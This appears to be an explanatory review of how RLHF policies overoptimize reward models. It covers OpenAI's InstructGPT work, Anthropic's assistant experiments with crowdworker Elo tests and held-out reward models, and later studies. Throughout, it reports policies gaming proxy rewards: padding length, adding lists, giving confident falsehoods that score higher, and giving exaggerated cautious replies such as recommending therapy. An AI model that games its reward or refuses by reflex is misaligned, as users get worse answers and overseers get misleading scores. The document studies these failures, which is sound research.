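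All InstructGPT policies, including the one with 175 billion parameters, were trained against 6-billion-parameter reward models. Larger reward models could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable and they would have made PPO require much more compute. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter models led to equally strong policies.

Labelers who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test also judged the finished models. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. This suggests that the win rates do not depend on the taste of the 40 or so contractors who supplied the data. The comparison does not test the reward score, because a policy could please both groups and still receive ratings well below what its reward score predicted.

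### A change in the labeling instructions

Even a complete curve for InstructGPT would have been hard to interpret, because the labelers' criteria changed between training and evaluation. The researchers told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

The later instructions still let labelers prefer a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes field such as medical or legal advice. In most other cases, labelers were supposed to rate the more truthful and harmless response higher.

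An example in the appendix shows how this could make the reward disagree with the rating. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. InstructGPT gives a paragraph of practical tips, while GPT-3 produces a list of unrelated questions. A labeler following the training instructions could reasonably have preferred InstructGPT's response because it does what the user asked, but a labeler following the final instructions would have much more reason to prefer GPT-3's useless but harmless list. A reward model that had learned the training labels perfectly would predict a preference for InstructGPT's response, and the evaluation would count this as an error.

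The size of the effect is hard to judge. Sexual, violent or otherwise harmful content was too rare in responses to customers' prompts for the researchers to find significant differences between models. Truthfulness probably mattered more often. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The new priorities may therefore even have raised InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3. In a comparison between two InstructGPT policies, they could favor either one.

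The confound does not affect the accuracy figures from the five labeler groups, because the training and test choices both came from the training data. It could affect the Likert scores for different KL and pretraining coefficients. The instructions changed during the project, and the paper does not say which version labelers followed when they graded those policies.

### Hedging

Ouyang and colleagues describe one flaw that may have passed from the labelers through the reward model to the policy. InstructGPT sometimes hedges when a question has a fairly clear answer. For example, they note that a pumpkin would probably explode if you fired a cannonball directly at it at high speed. When asked what would happen, InstructGPT replies that there is no way to predict this accurately, lists several factors that might matter, and offers outcomes ranging from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating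 it.

The InstructGPT paper suggests that the hedging may have begun with the instructions to labelers, which told them to reward "epistemic humility", a willingness to admit uncertainty. Labelers may then have preferred responses that hedged, the reward model would have learned to score those responses higher, and PPO would have strengthened the pattern. The paper does not test this explanation.

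The explanation is consistent with two different errors. Labelers may have preferred hedged answers even to simple questions. The reward model would then have predicted their preferences correctly, and the problem would lie in the preferences themselves, so comparing reward with those labelers' ratings could not reveal it. Or labelers may have rewarded hedging only where the answer was uncertain, and the reward model also gave it high scores where it wasn't. A policy could then raise its score by hedging everywhere while people liked its answers less. The summarization researchers had used pairs of edited and original summaries to show that their reward model overvalued length. The same test, with direct and hedged answers to easy questions, would have distinguished between the two errors here.

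The final evaluation instructions discourage at least one kind of hedging. In their example, a user asks why a politician went to jail, although the politician never did. The instructions say that a response should reject the premise rather than call the matter unclear. They also warn against long or rambling answers. If labelers had no such guidance when they produced the training data, the change in instructions would have made the reward model look worse on hedged, long or rambling responses.

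InstructGPT's automatic scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, show little sign of excessive hedging. An evasive answer can count as truthful but uninformative. In the standard question-and-answer format, 71.2% of the 175-billion-parameter model's answers were truthful and 68.9% were both truthful and informative, compared with 51.5% and 27.1% for the supervised model. The format may have discouraged hedging, though, because six sample questions with answers came before each question.

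The automatic TruthfulQA scores also came from models trained to judge truthfulness in place of people. The researchers thank two of TruthfulQA's creators in their acknowledgments for pointing out that these scores overstated the PPO models' gains, and the main text relies on human evaluations instead. OpenAI had not trained its policies against the automatic scores, so a model used as a judge can overrate an RLHF model even when nobody has optimized the RLHF model against it.

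## Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant: the reward model predicts larger gains than crowdworkers report

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic saved snapshots of their final assistants during training, had crowdworkers compare them in live conversations, and plotted the resulting Elo scores beside those the reward model predicted. The InstructGPT paper, published the same year, has no such graph. The Elo scores from crowdworkers rose a great deal, but the reward model had predicted significantly larger gains. In an appendix, they try to explain the difference.

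### The crowdworkers and the live test

Anthropic recruited raters from the freelancing site Upwork and from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers were based in the US and held the site's "master" qualification. About 30 regulars, split roughly evenly between the two sites, received the high-priority tasks, but the Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80–85% of the regulars' comparisons in a typical week. The researchers chose regulars by reading their conversations and looking for sophisticated, varied writing, because they expected good writers to judge well too. They did not filter anyone for agreement with other raters.

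In ordinary data collection, a crowdworker picks the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn and continues the conversation from there. The snapshot test used the same interface, but the two responses came from different snapshots. A conversation typically yields about four comparisons.

Anthropic had developed this procedure for an earlier paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which describes two precautions. The researchers randomized the position of each model's response, and they displayed all responses at the speed of the slowest model so that workers could not easily recognize a model by its speed.

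Both snapshots answer the same message after the same conversation, which makes the comparison fair at each turn. But the worker always continues from the response they liked better, so a weak snapshot often continues a conversation that a stronger one's earlier responses have improved. The 2021 paper describes a related bias, in which weaker models tend to do worse early in a dialogue and this affects what can happen later. If a good conversation history helps weak snapshots more than strong ones, the live test would understate the gap between them. The size of this effect is unknown.

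When a worker was unsure which response was better, Anthropic discarded the comparison. Discarding these comparisons pushes win rates away from 50%. If a model wins 30 comparisons, loses 20 and workers are unsure about another 50, its win rate is 60% if the unsure cases are dropped and 55% if each counts as half a win. Anthropic applied the same rule to the reward model's training data, so it should have affected predicted and measured win rates alike.

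### Fitting Elo scores to the win counts

Suppose that snapshot A wins *N_A* comparisons against snapshot B and loses *N_B*. Write *r* for a snapshot's Elo score divided by 174, which puts it on the same scale as the reward. The log-likelihood of these counts is

$$\log P = N_A\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)+N_B\log\sigma(r_B-r_A),$$

where σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss.

Bai and colleagues add up this expression over all the pairs of models they tested and choose the ratings that make the total as large as possible. The expression is the reward model's training loss with the sign reversed. Training a reward model fits a score to each response, while the Elo calculation fits one number to each snapshot. Both use the same formula to turn differences into preference rates, so the predicted and measured curves can share an axis.

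With only two snapshots, the best fit reproduces the observed win rate exactly. If A wins 300 comparisons and loses 100, the fitted difference is ln 3, or about 1.1, which is 191 Elo points. The standard error would be about 20 points if the 400 comparisons were independent, but several come from each conversation and share a crowdworker and a topic, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

With three or more snapshots, a single set of ratings has to fit every pair at once, and it may not fit any pair exactly.

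### Predicted and measured gains

Anthropic ran the test on two 52-billion-parameter policies, one trained to be helpful and harmless and the other only to be helpful. Both started from a "context-distilled" model, which Anthropic had fine-tuned to behave as if a set of polite, helpful sample conversations preceded every user's message. The researchers set the starting model's Elo score to zero and measured later snapshots of each policy against it. Crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, even for the policy also trained to be harmless.

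The predicted curve shows the reward model's average scores on held-out prompts, converted to Elo points.

Crowdworkers' ratings rose significantly over training for both policies, but the paper reports that the predictions "significantly overestimate the empirical Elos". It shows the gap only in graphs, without giving a figure, so the gap's direction is much clearer than its size. The improvement was real but smaller than the reward model predicted, and the paper describes no point at which crowdworkers began to like the newer snapshots less. This is a milder problem than the one OpenAI found in summarization, where labelers liked the most heavily optimized policies less even as the predicted preference for them rose.

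Bai and colleagues suggest three causes for the gap. The held-out prompts differed from the live conversations, a single scale may misrepresent preferences between pairs of snapshots, and the reward model may have overrated the trained policy's responses, which is the failure that matters most for RLHF.

### Four measurements of the same snapshots

To separate these causes, the researchers calculated two more curves that lie conceptually between the original prediction and the crowdworkers' ratings.

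| Measurement | Responses judged | Judge | Conversion to Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Replies to held-out prompts | Reward model | Average score × 174 |
| Mean score on live data | Replies in the crowdworkers' conversations | Reward model | Average score × 174 |
| Ranking on live data | Replies in the crowdworkers' conversations | Reward model | Fit to its choice in each pair |
| Crowdworker preferences | Replies in the crowdworkers' conversations | Crowdworkers | Fit to their choice in each pair |

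The first two measurements use the same reward model and the same conversion, but the first uses held-out prompts and the second uses live conversations. A held-out prompt is a conversation that a crowdworker once had with some other model, and the snapshot writes only the final reply. In the live test, the two snapshots being compared wrote every reply from the beginning. This difference accounted for a significant share of the gap, and the researchers call the shift "surprisingly non-trivial".

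The crowdworkers' requests may also have differed from the held-out prompts, which came from older conversations. Midway through the project, Anthropic sent its regular crowdworkers suggestions for more advanced conversations, such as pasting in a long document and asking questions about it, or having the assistant write something one paragraph at a time. Live conversations after that message may have been harder than the older ones. The policies had also trained on prompts much like the held-out ones, so they may have improved more on those than on later requests.

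This part of the gap provides little evidence about whether the reward model misjudged human preference. A policy can improve by 300 Elo points on one kind of conversation and 200 on another. A developer who expected the 300-point gain on the training curve will still be disappointed by the 200, but people asked to compare replies to the held-out prompts might also have given ratings that showed a 300-point gain.

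The third measurement replaces average scores with choices, recording only which response scored higher, not by how much. If the reward model usually ranked responses correctly but exaggerated how far apart they were, this change should have brought the curve closer to the crowdworkers' ratings, but it made no significant difference.

The two methods could easily have given different results. If a late snapshot's reply scores 1 higher than an early snapshot's in every pair, the average implies a lead of 174 Elo points, but the late snapshot wins every comparison, so no finite Elo lead fits. If its reply scores 4 higher in half the pairs and 2 lower in the rest, the average still implies 174 points, but the wins are evenly split and the fitted lead is zero. The two curves nearly matched, which suggests that the overestimate did not come mainly from a few pairs with extreme scores.

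The last two measurements use the same pairs of responses and the same fitting method. They differ only in the judge, which is the reward model in the first and crowdworkers in the second. The remaining gap between them therefore comes from the reward model choosing differently from crowdworkers.

Some of that difference would appear even with a perfect reward model. If 73% of crowdworkers would prefer the late snapshot's reply in every pair, a perfect reward model would score that reply 1 point higher each time, which correctly predicts the 73%. But counting the higher-scoring reply as the winner gives the late snapshot 100% of the comparisons, while crowdworkers give it 73%. A fairer calculation would credit the late snapshot with 0.73 of a win in each pair. Kargi and Salinas made a similar correction for language models acting as judges, and it reduced their rating errors considerably.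 The Anthropic appendix does not include this calculation, so it is uncertain how much of the gap comes from the reward model misjudging the policy.

The average score on live data avoids that problem but has others. Converting it to a win rate assumes that every pair differs by the average amount, which can overstate the win rate. The averages for different snapshots may also come from different conversations, where scores are not strictly comparable.

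### Why two gains of 2 need not add up to 4

None of the four measurements isolates the second cause, which Bai and colleagues describe as scores failing to be transitive. Suppose the reward model gives snapshot A a lead of 2 over snapshot B, and B a lead of 2 over snapshot C. Each lead predicts an 88% win rate, and both predictions may be right. A's lead over C is then 4, which predicts a 98% win rate, but people might prefer A to C only 95% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2.9. The reward model would then be overconfident about distant snapshots even though it is calibrated for neighboring ones.

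"Transitive" usually means something weaker. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) calls a game transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, where "beats" means wins more often than not. The three snapshots easily meet this definition. They violate additivity, the stronger assumption behind Elo scores that the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C sum to the log-odds of A beating C.

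Elo scores fitted to these win rates, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, put A about 622 points above C, whereas the reward model predicts 695. The fitted scores imply win rates of 86% between neighbors, slightly too low, and 97% for A over C, slightly too high. In this example, the predicted curve overshoots the measured one by more than 70 points, even though the reward model was right about every pair of neighbors.

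In harder cases the fit can even rank players in the wrong order. Bertrand and colleagues describe three players, where the first beats each of the others slightly more than half the time and the second nearly always beats the third. If those win rates are 55% and 95%, and each pair plays the same number of games, the first player wins 55% of its games overall and the second wins 70%, so Elo ranks the second player higher.

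Rater error is a simple reason to expect crowdworkers' comparisons to show smaller gains than the reward model predicts when the snapshots are far apart. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a direct comparison between a snapshot and the starting model could never show a lead above 2.9 in reward, or about 510 Elo points.

Votes on language models depart from the single-scale assumption, but the effect seems small. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) analyzed about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. One statistical test failed to reject the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes a single scale, and a second, designed for datasets with many games per player, rejected it (*p* = 0.001). Yet Elo predicted the votes about as well as systems that allow for cycles. Its average prediction loss was 0.6607, compared with 0.6611 for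 a system that gives each model several numbers and 0.6619 for one that tracks every pair separately. Random guessing would give 0.693.

On this evidence, a failure of additivity is unlikely to explain a large gap by itself. But Tang and colleagues studied ratings fitted to people's votes, and a reward model's scores could add up less well. The problem should also be worst in comparisons between snapshots from opposite ends of a training run.

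Anthropic hired professional writers to write good assistant replies, then had crowdworkers compare them with replies from both final models. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model's replies to the writers' 56% of the time, and the helpfulness-only model's 51% of the time, which implies a lead of about 35 Elo points for the helpful and harmless model. But when crowdworkers compared the models for helpfulness in ordinary conversations, they preferred those trained only for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the writers' prompts, which differed from those in the usual conversations, so this may be another case where changing the prompts changed the result.

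The reward model typically scored the models' replies above the writers', while crowdworkers only slightly preferred the models' replies. The researchers suspect that the high scores largely reflect policies overfitted to the reward model. They also used the reward model to choose which replies to show, but they took the median-scoring reply of 17 rather than the best, so this should not have inflated the scores much.

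### Calibration on familiar and high-scoring responses

The gap is more surprising because the reward models had done well on held-out comparisons. Anthropic set aside 35% of the data for this check, instead of the usual 5%, to get more precise estimates. The model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated, and the one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident.

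An under-confident model understates how often people prefer the higher-scoring response. If the reward model had also been under-confident in the snapshot test, it would have predicted too small a gain, but it overestimated the gain. The cause of the overestimate was therefore probably not visible in the comparison data.

Bai and colleagues conclude that developers can rely on the scores only within the range covered by the calibration tests. To examine the top of that range, they tested only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and the reward model's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They say this is because sophisticated responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

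The last reason would lower accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model, which is right 88% of the time on pairs whose scores differ by 2 but only 62% of the time on pairs whose scores differ by 0.5. Falling accuracy therefore does not prove that high scores are miscalibrated, but it does mean that the reward model gives less guidance in that range. The researchers expected diminishing returns from further training once a policy scored high enough.

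The reward model could also score the worse response much higher. On a separate set of comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it gave the better response the higher score 86% of the time, compared with a mean human score of 75% reported by another group. Its worst error was on a question about how American presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant says it does not know and suggests Google. In the other, it says it has searched Google and confidently gives the number of electors as 270 (actually 538) and the number needed to win as 250 (actually 270). The reward model scored the second response much higher. Anthropic's staff had written that response by hand, so it was unlike the model-written responses in the training data, but a policy that learned to write this way could have received a high reward.

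Comparing scores with crowdworkers' ratings might not expose such a policy. The researchers did not expect crowdworkers to check facts thoroughly, and noted that crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web addresses. If the same falsehoods raise both crowdworkers' ratings and reward model scores, predicted and measured Elo will agree.

In harmlessness training, policies could score high while behaving poorly. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range. The training data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, because crowdworkers in the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behavior and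 chose the *more* harmful response at each turn, which made the conversations worse as they went on. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

### What the 63% agreement rate means

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons, a rate they call poor. At OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with their labelers 77% of the time on one set of summaries. The Anthropic figure comes from about 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone makes it uncertain by about five points either way. The sample may also have been unusually hard, since the reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

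Low agreement could help explain why the reward model predicted larger gains than crowdworkers reported only if crowdworkers chose less consistently in the snapshot test than in the training data. Careless choices move win rates toward 50%, but the reward model learned from choices of the same kind, so a calibrated model would have learned smaller score differences to match. Crowdworkers may have been less consistent in the snapshot test because the responses were often better and harder to tell apart.

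The earlier Anthropic paper found signs of such a limit. Its Elo scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size up to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe the two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the plateau to the limited training of the contractors, who had received only simple instructions and had a reason to finish quickly. A later snapshot may likewise have been better in ways that crowdworkers did not notice, in which case their ratings would understate its quality. The reward model's forecast would still have been wrong, because the model was trained to predict crowdworkers' choices.

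The largest reward model's rankings matched the choices of Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers' choices did. This can happen because a model fitted to many people's choices averages out some of their individual mistakes. Crowdworkers' ratings are therefore an imperfect standard for quality, though they are the right standard for testing the reward model's predictions.

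Agreement is difficult to interpret in open-ended conversation. When Anthropic had workers review one another's choices, those who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because the responses they chose between were harder to judge.

### Weekly retraining

Bai and colleagues believed that the reward model became unreliable at high scores because it had seen too few high-scoring responses. They collected more through a process they call "iterated online RLHF". They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, and trained new policies against those. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks.

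Anthropic trained new models from scratch in each round of its "online" training, a term that often describes a single model that keeps learning as data arrive. RLHF can make a policy's responses less varied, which would make the new comparisons less varied too. The researchers therefore deployed several snapshots from different rounds at once, which also let them compare the snapshots.

By the end, they had three sets of helpfulness comparisons:

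| Source of the responses | Comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-*n* sampling, usually with *n* = 16 | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies from the weekly rounds | 22,000 | 67% |

The final reward model gave higher scores to the responses from each successive source. This is weak evidence that quality improved, because the later policies were trained to raise the scores of closely related reward models. The reward model's accuracy fell as the scores rose, which Bai and colleagues take as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. They see this as a reason for optimism about the weekly rounds, which trained the reward model on these difficult comparisons. Without that training, it might have been less than 67% accurate.

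*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for collecting comparisons of the changing policy's responses, not just more comparisons of the starting model's. It attributes overoptimization to distribution shift combined with a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly. Training makes such a model most accurate on the responses most common in its training data. Once the policy produces different responses, a reward model fitted to those would be better. Even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's responses would therefore not lead training to the best policy.

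The weekly rounds did not close the gap between predicted and measured Elo. Anthropic's comparison used snapshots of the final policies, whose reward models had already trained on all three sets of data. The paper has no matching curve for an earlier round, so it does not show whether the gap had narrowed. The new data could not have helped much with harmlessness, because the weekly rounds collected only helpfulness comparisons.

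### The test with equal amounts of data

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to those trained on the first two sets alone. But the newer policies also drew on about 20% more data, trained for four passes over each batch of samples instead of one, and used reward models that could process twice as much of a conversation.

The researchers therefore trained one reward model on the 44,000 comparisons from the context-distilled model and another on an even mixture of about 15,000 from each source. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using the same settings and only helpfulness data. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from both runs and clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

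So the gain did not come only from more data or better settings. But the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from the weekly policies, since a third of the mixture came from best-of-*n* sampling. The two policies also trained on somewhat different prompts, because each run took its human-written prompts from its own set of comparisons. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the later comparisons may have had better labels as well as better responses.

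The test also measured which policy people preferred, not how accurately either reward model predicted that preference. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) comes closer to measuring that accuracy, in a simulation with four rounds of retraining. It used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters and much smaller reward models as proxies. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell sharply once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats, and it eventually became negative. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence.

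Retraining worked best when Wolf and colleagues pooled the comparisons from every round and restarted the policy from the original supervised model each time, much as Anthropic had done. Pooling also gave later reward models more data, which helps on its own, but methods that kept the amount of data constant still improved substantially over the first round, consistent with Anthropic's equal-size test. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization.

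Most of the benefit came early, with gains shrinking after about three rounds. A small amount of overoptimization remained after four rounds under every method tested. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the raters were simulated, so gains may start to shrink after a different number of rounds for an assistant like Anthropic's.

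## Anthropic's second check: a reward model the policy was not trained against

A snapshot test needs new human judgments for every policy. Bai and colleagues also ran a check that required less new labeling because it reused comparisons crowdworkers had already made. They split the comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of them. Then they scored the policies with both reward models. If a policy exploits quirks that its own reward model learned from one half of the data, the other model should give it a lower score.

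The paper calls the proxy the "train PM" and the held-out reward model the "test PM", by analogy with training and test sets in supervised learning. Meta later used a second reward model in a similar role in its work on Llama 2.

### Two sets of runs

The data were everything Anthropic had collected before the weekly rounds, about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so each reward model learned from roughly 70,000. Halving the data probably cost little accuracy. For reward models trained only on helpfulness, the researchers fitted

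$$\text{accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\,\log\frac{D}{8\times 10^{4}},$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, as elsewhere in the paper, half as much data lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. Shrinking the model from 52 billion parameters to 13 million lowers it by about six.

Policies and reward models came in seven sizes across that range, each about four times the size of the last. In the first set of runs, all seven policies trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the second, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Held-out reward models of all seven sizes then scored every policy, which gave 49 combinations in each set.

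The researchers limited responses to 32 tokens, about two dozen words, compared with 128 in their other runs, which left the policy little room to raise its score by writing longer responses. Singhal and Xu (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that longer responses accounted for much of the reward that policies gained in three RLHF settings. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement over supervised models. With a higher limit, Anthropic's two reward models might have diverged sooner, or later if both overvalued length in the same way.

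### Mean removal

Each reward model has its own arbitrary zero point, so a gap between two models' curves could be due only to different zero points. Bai and colleagues therefore scored several thousand held-out samples with each model and subtracted that model's average from all its scores. After this "mean removal", a response that scores 5 on a model with an average of 4, and 2 on a model with an average of 1, scores 1 on both.

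Subtracting one constant per model doesn't remove the separate constants for each prompt. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with these by adding a small penalty to the loss that pushes the two scores in each training pair to sum to zero. The prompt constants have little effect on Anthropic's curves, because over the same prompts they shift the gap by a fixed amount and cannot make it widen during training.

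Removing the mean also leaves the spread of the scores unchanged. If one model's scores were all twice as far from its average as the other's, the curves would separate even though the two models ranked every response identically. Gao and colleagues guarded against this by rescaling their proxy scores on a validation set, as well as setting each model's average for the initial policy to zero. Two models of the same size, trained on equal amounts of similar data, should have similar spreads. A difference in spread would also separate the curves as soon as the reward began to rise, and Anthropic's curves did not separate that early.

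### The divergence at 150,000 samples

The two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 of its own responses. After that, the proxy gave the policy a higher average score than the held-out model did. Bai and colleagues conclude that the policy had overoptimized on the proxy and made the proxy overconfident. Policies of other sizes showed a similar pattern. Both scores still rose over training, so the held-out scores don't indicate that the policy became worse than when it started.

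*Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF separates overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does better on its training data than on held-out data for the same task. An overoptimized policy improves at the proxy task, even on held-out data, but that task no longer matches what users want. Lambert presents Anthropic's experiment as a way to measure overoptimization, but by this definition it mainly detects overfitting, because the two halves of the data are samples of one task. If a reward model overfits its half, the policy can exploit the resulting errors. The reward model can also have faults that training on any half of the data would have produced, and the held-out model will tend to share those.

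### Larger reward models were more robust

Bai and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that larger reward models withstand optimization better. After 200,000 samples, larger policies had higher held-out scores, and scores rose more steeply with policy size when the held-out model was itself large. Larger reward models therefore distinguished the policies more sharply, but this is weak evidence of robustness. A calibrated small reward model that is unsure which of two responses people prefer will give them similar scores, as it should.

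The comparison between the two sets of runs is more direct, because the main difference between them was the size of the reward model. In one set, policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter model. In the other, policies of the same sizes trained against a 52-billion-parameter proxy. Even the smallest reward model is only about six points less accurate than the largest, according to the fitted formula. A modest weakness on ordinary comparisons can evidently become a serious one when a policy optimizes against the reward model.

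Two things complicate these results. First, nearly all the comparisons involved responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small policies were writing text unlike the reward models' training data. Bai and colleagues suspect that this made the small policies' training unstable, and they cut some runs short. Second, the final scores came from a model the same size as the proxy in the more successful set. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on benchmark questions, models of similar size or from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes. Some of the large proxy's advantage could therefore come from its resemblance to the evaluator.

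Later work mostly supports the conclusion about size. When Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied only the reward model, the term that lowers the gold score shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

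*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compares reward models of 7 billion to 72 billion parameters on a single policy. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses when trained with the smallest reward model, while response length was much more stable with the largest.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested language models as judges of which of two stories is better. Among judges that answered directly, larger ones trained better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set but usually trained worse policies, so accuracy on held-out comparisons is an unreliable guide to robustness. Another learned evaluator, with 32 billion parameters, ranked the policies, and a limited follow-up with a different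 judge was inconclusive.

### Errors the two reward models share

Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive because the two reward models may have "correlated robustness failures". Both models began as language models trained on Anthropic's pretraining data, then learned from comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Their training differed only in the last stage, when each used a different half of the crowdworker data. Many of the choices in both halves came from the same people, since about 20 crowdworkers had supplied roughly 80% of the data early in the project. Unless the split kept conversations whole, both models also learned from many of the same exchanges.

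A simple model shows what such overlap does to the test. Suppose that

$$r_{\text{proxy}}=h+s+e_1,\qquad r_{\text{held-out}}=h+s+e_2,$$

where *h* is the score that would predict people's choices correctly, *s* is an error both reward models make, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are errors particular to each. Let all four be independent and normally distributed, with *h* accounting for 50% of the variance in each score, *s* for 30% and the individual error for 20%. Selecting responses that raise the proxy score by 2 then raises the held-out score by 1.6 on average, but raises *h* by only 1.

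When rewards are converted to win rates, the proxy predicts that people will prefer the new responses 88% of the time and the held-out model predicts 83%, but people prefer them 73% of the time. Measured in reward, the gap between the two models is less than half of the proxy's error. Adding more reward models would not help if they all shared *s*. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging many reward models removes unbiased individual errors, but that reward hacking persists when the models share errors.

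The size of *s* at Anthropic is unknown, but experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues at Google suggest that it can be substantial. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, on datasets that included OpenAI's summarization comparisons and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out pairs.

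The reward models agreed much less about responses chosen by best-of-*n* sampling. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network scored that response higher than models from a different network. This gap remained at the largest size tested, 3 billion parameters. Eisenstein and colleagues say that Anthropic's test may therefore understate reward hacking. The parallel is imperfect because their related models all trained on the same comparisons, while Anthropic's trained on different halves of the comparison data. But even their unrelated models shared an architecture and a source of text, so they could share many mistakes too.

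Training on preference data does not easily remove the biases a reward model acquires in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models on the same comparisons. The Llama reward models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma ones to words about love and relationships. The difference narrowed early in training and then leveled off. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, more than either half of Anthropic's data contained. The models in this study were small and scored one-word answers, so the threshold may not apply to Anthropic's models.

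A policy can also exploit an error shared by reward models from different pretraining runs. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After RLHF, Eisenstein and colleagues found lists in about half the responses from policies trained against three of their five reward models, and from a policy trained against the average of all five. If one of these three models had served as the proxy and another as the held-out model, both scores could have risen as the policy wrote more lists.

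They also scored their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a general language model not trained on those data. Scoring with the general model revealed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as policies moved further from their starting point. An evaluator can evidently overstate a policy's quality because it was trained on the same comparisons as the proxy reward model.

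Agreement among several evaluators should be discounted in the same way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes low disagreement as "not a certificate of external correctness". *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten language models used as judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, two judges with that correlation are worth about 1.7, and two reward models with the same pretraining could easily be worth less.

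A more recent design uses evaluators that have less in common. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies using one model to check responses against a rubric, then had a panel of three models from different companies check the same responses. When the training checker was weak, its reward rose sharply while the panel's reward leveled off. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With a stronger checker, the two rewards stayed close.

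Judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained against the stronger checker, but judges without it preferred the original model, so that close agreement did not show that the responses were better overall. The rubric rewarded completeness more than it penalized errors or irrelevance, and every checker that followed it had the same bias.

### Divergence and the peak of human preference

In the simple model above, human preference keeps rising no matter how far apart the two scores move, so the 150,000-sample mark does not show when human preference peaks.

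Human preference could also peak before the two reward models' scores diverge. If the policy first exploits an error that both models share, their scores will rise together while people come to like the responses less. Close agreement between the models up to 150,000 samples is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with crowdworkers, whose ratings of Anthropic's later assistants fell short of the reward model's predictions. The divergence does show that by then the proxy's scores had begun to include gains that did not appear in the scores of a model trained on other comparisons.

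The exact number is also specific to this setup. Gao and colleagues found less overoptimization when reward models were trained on more data, so a proxy trained on all of Anthropic's comparisons might have stayed reliable for longer.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness scores

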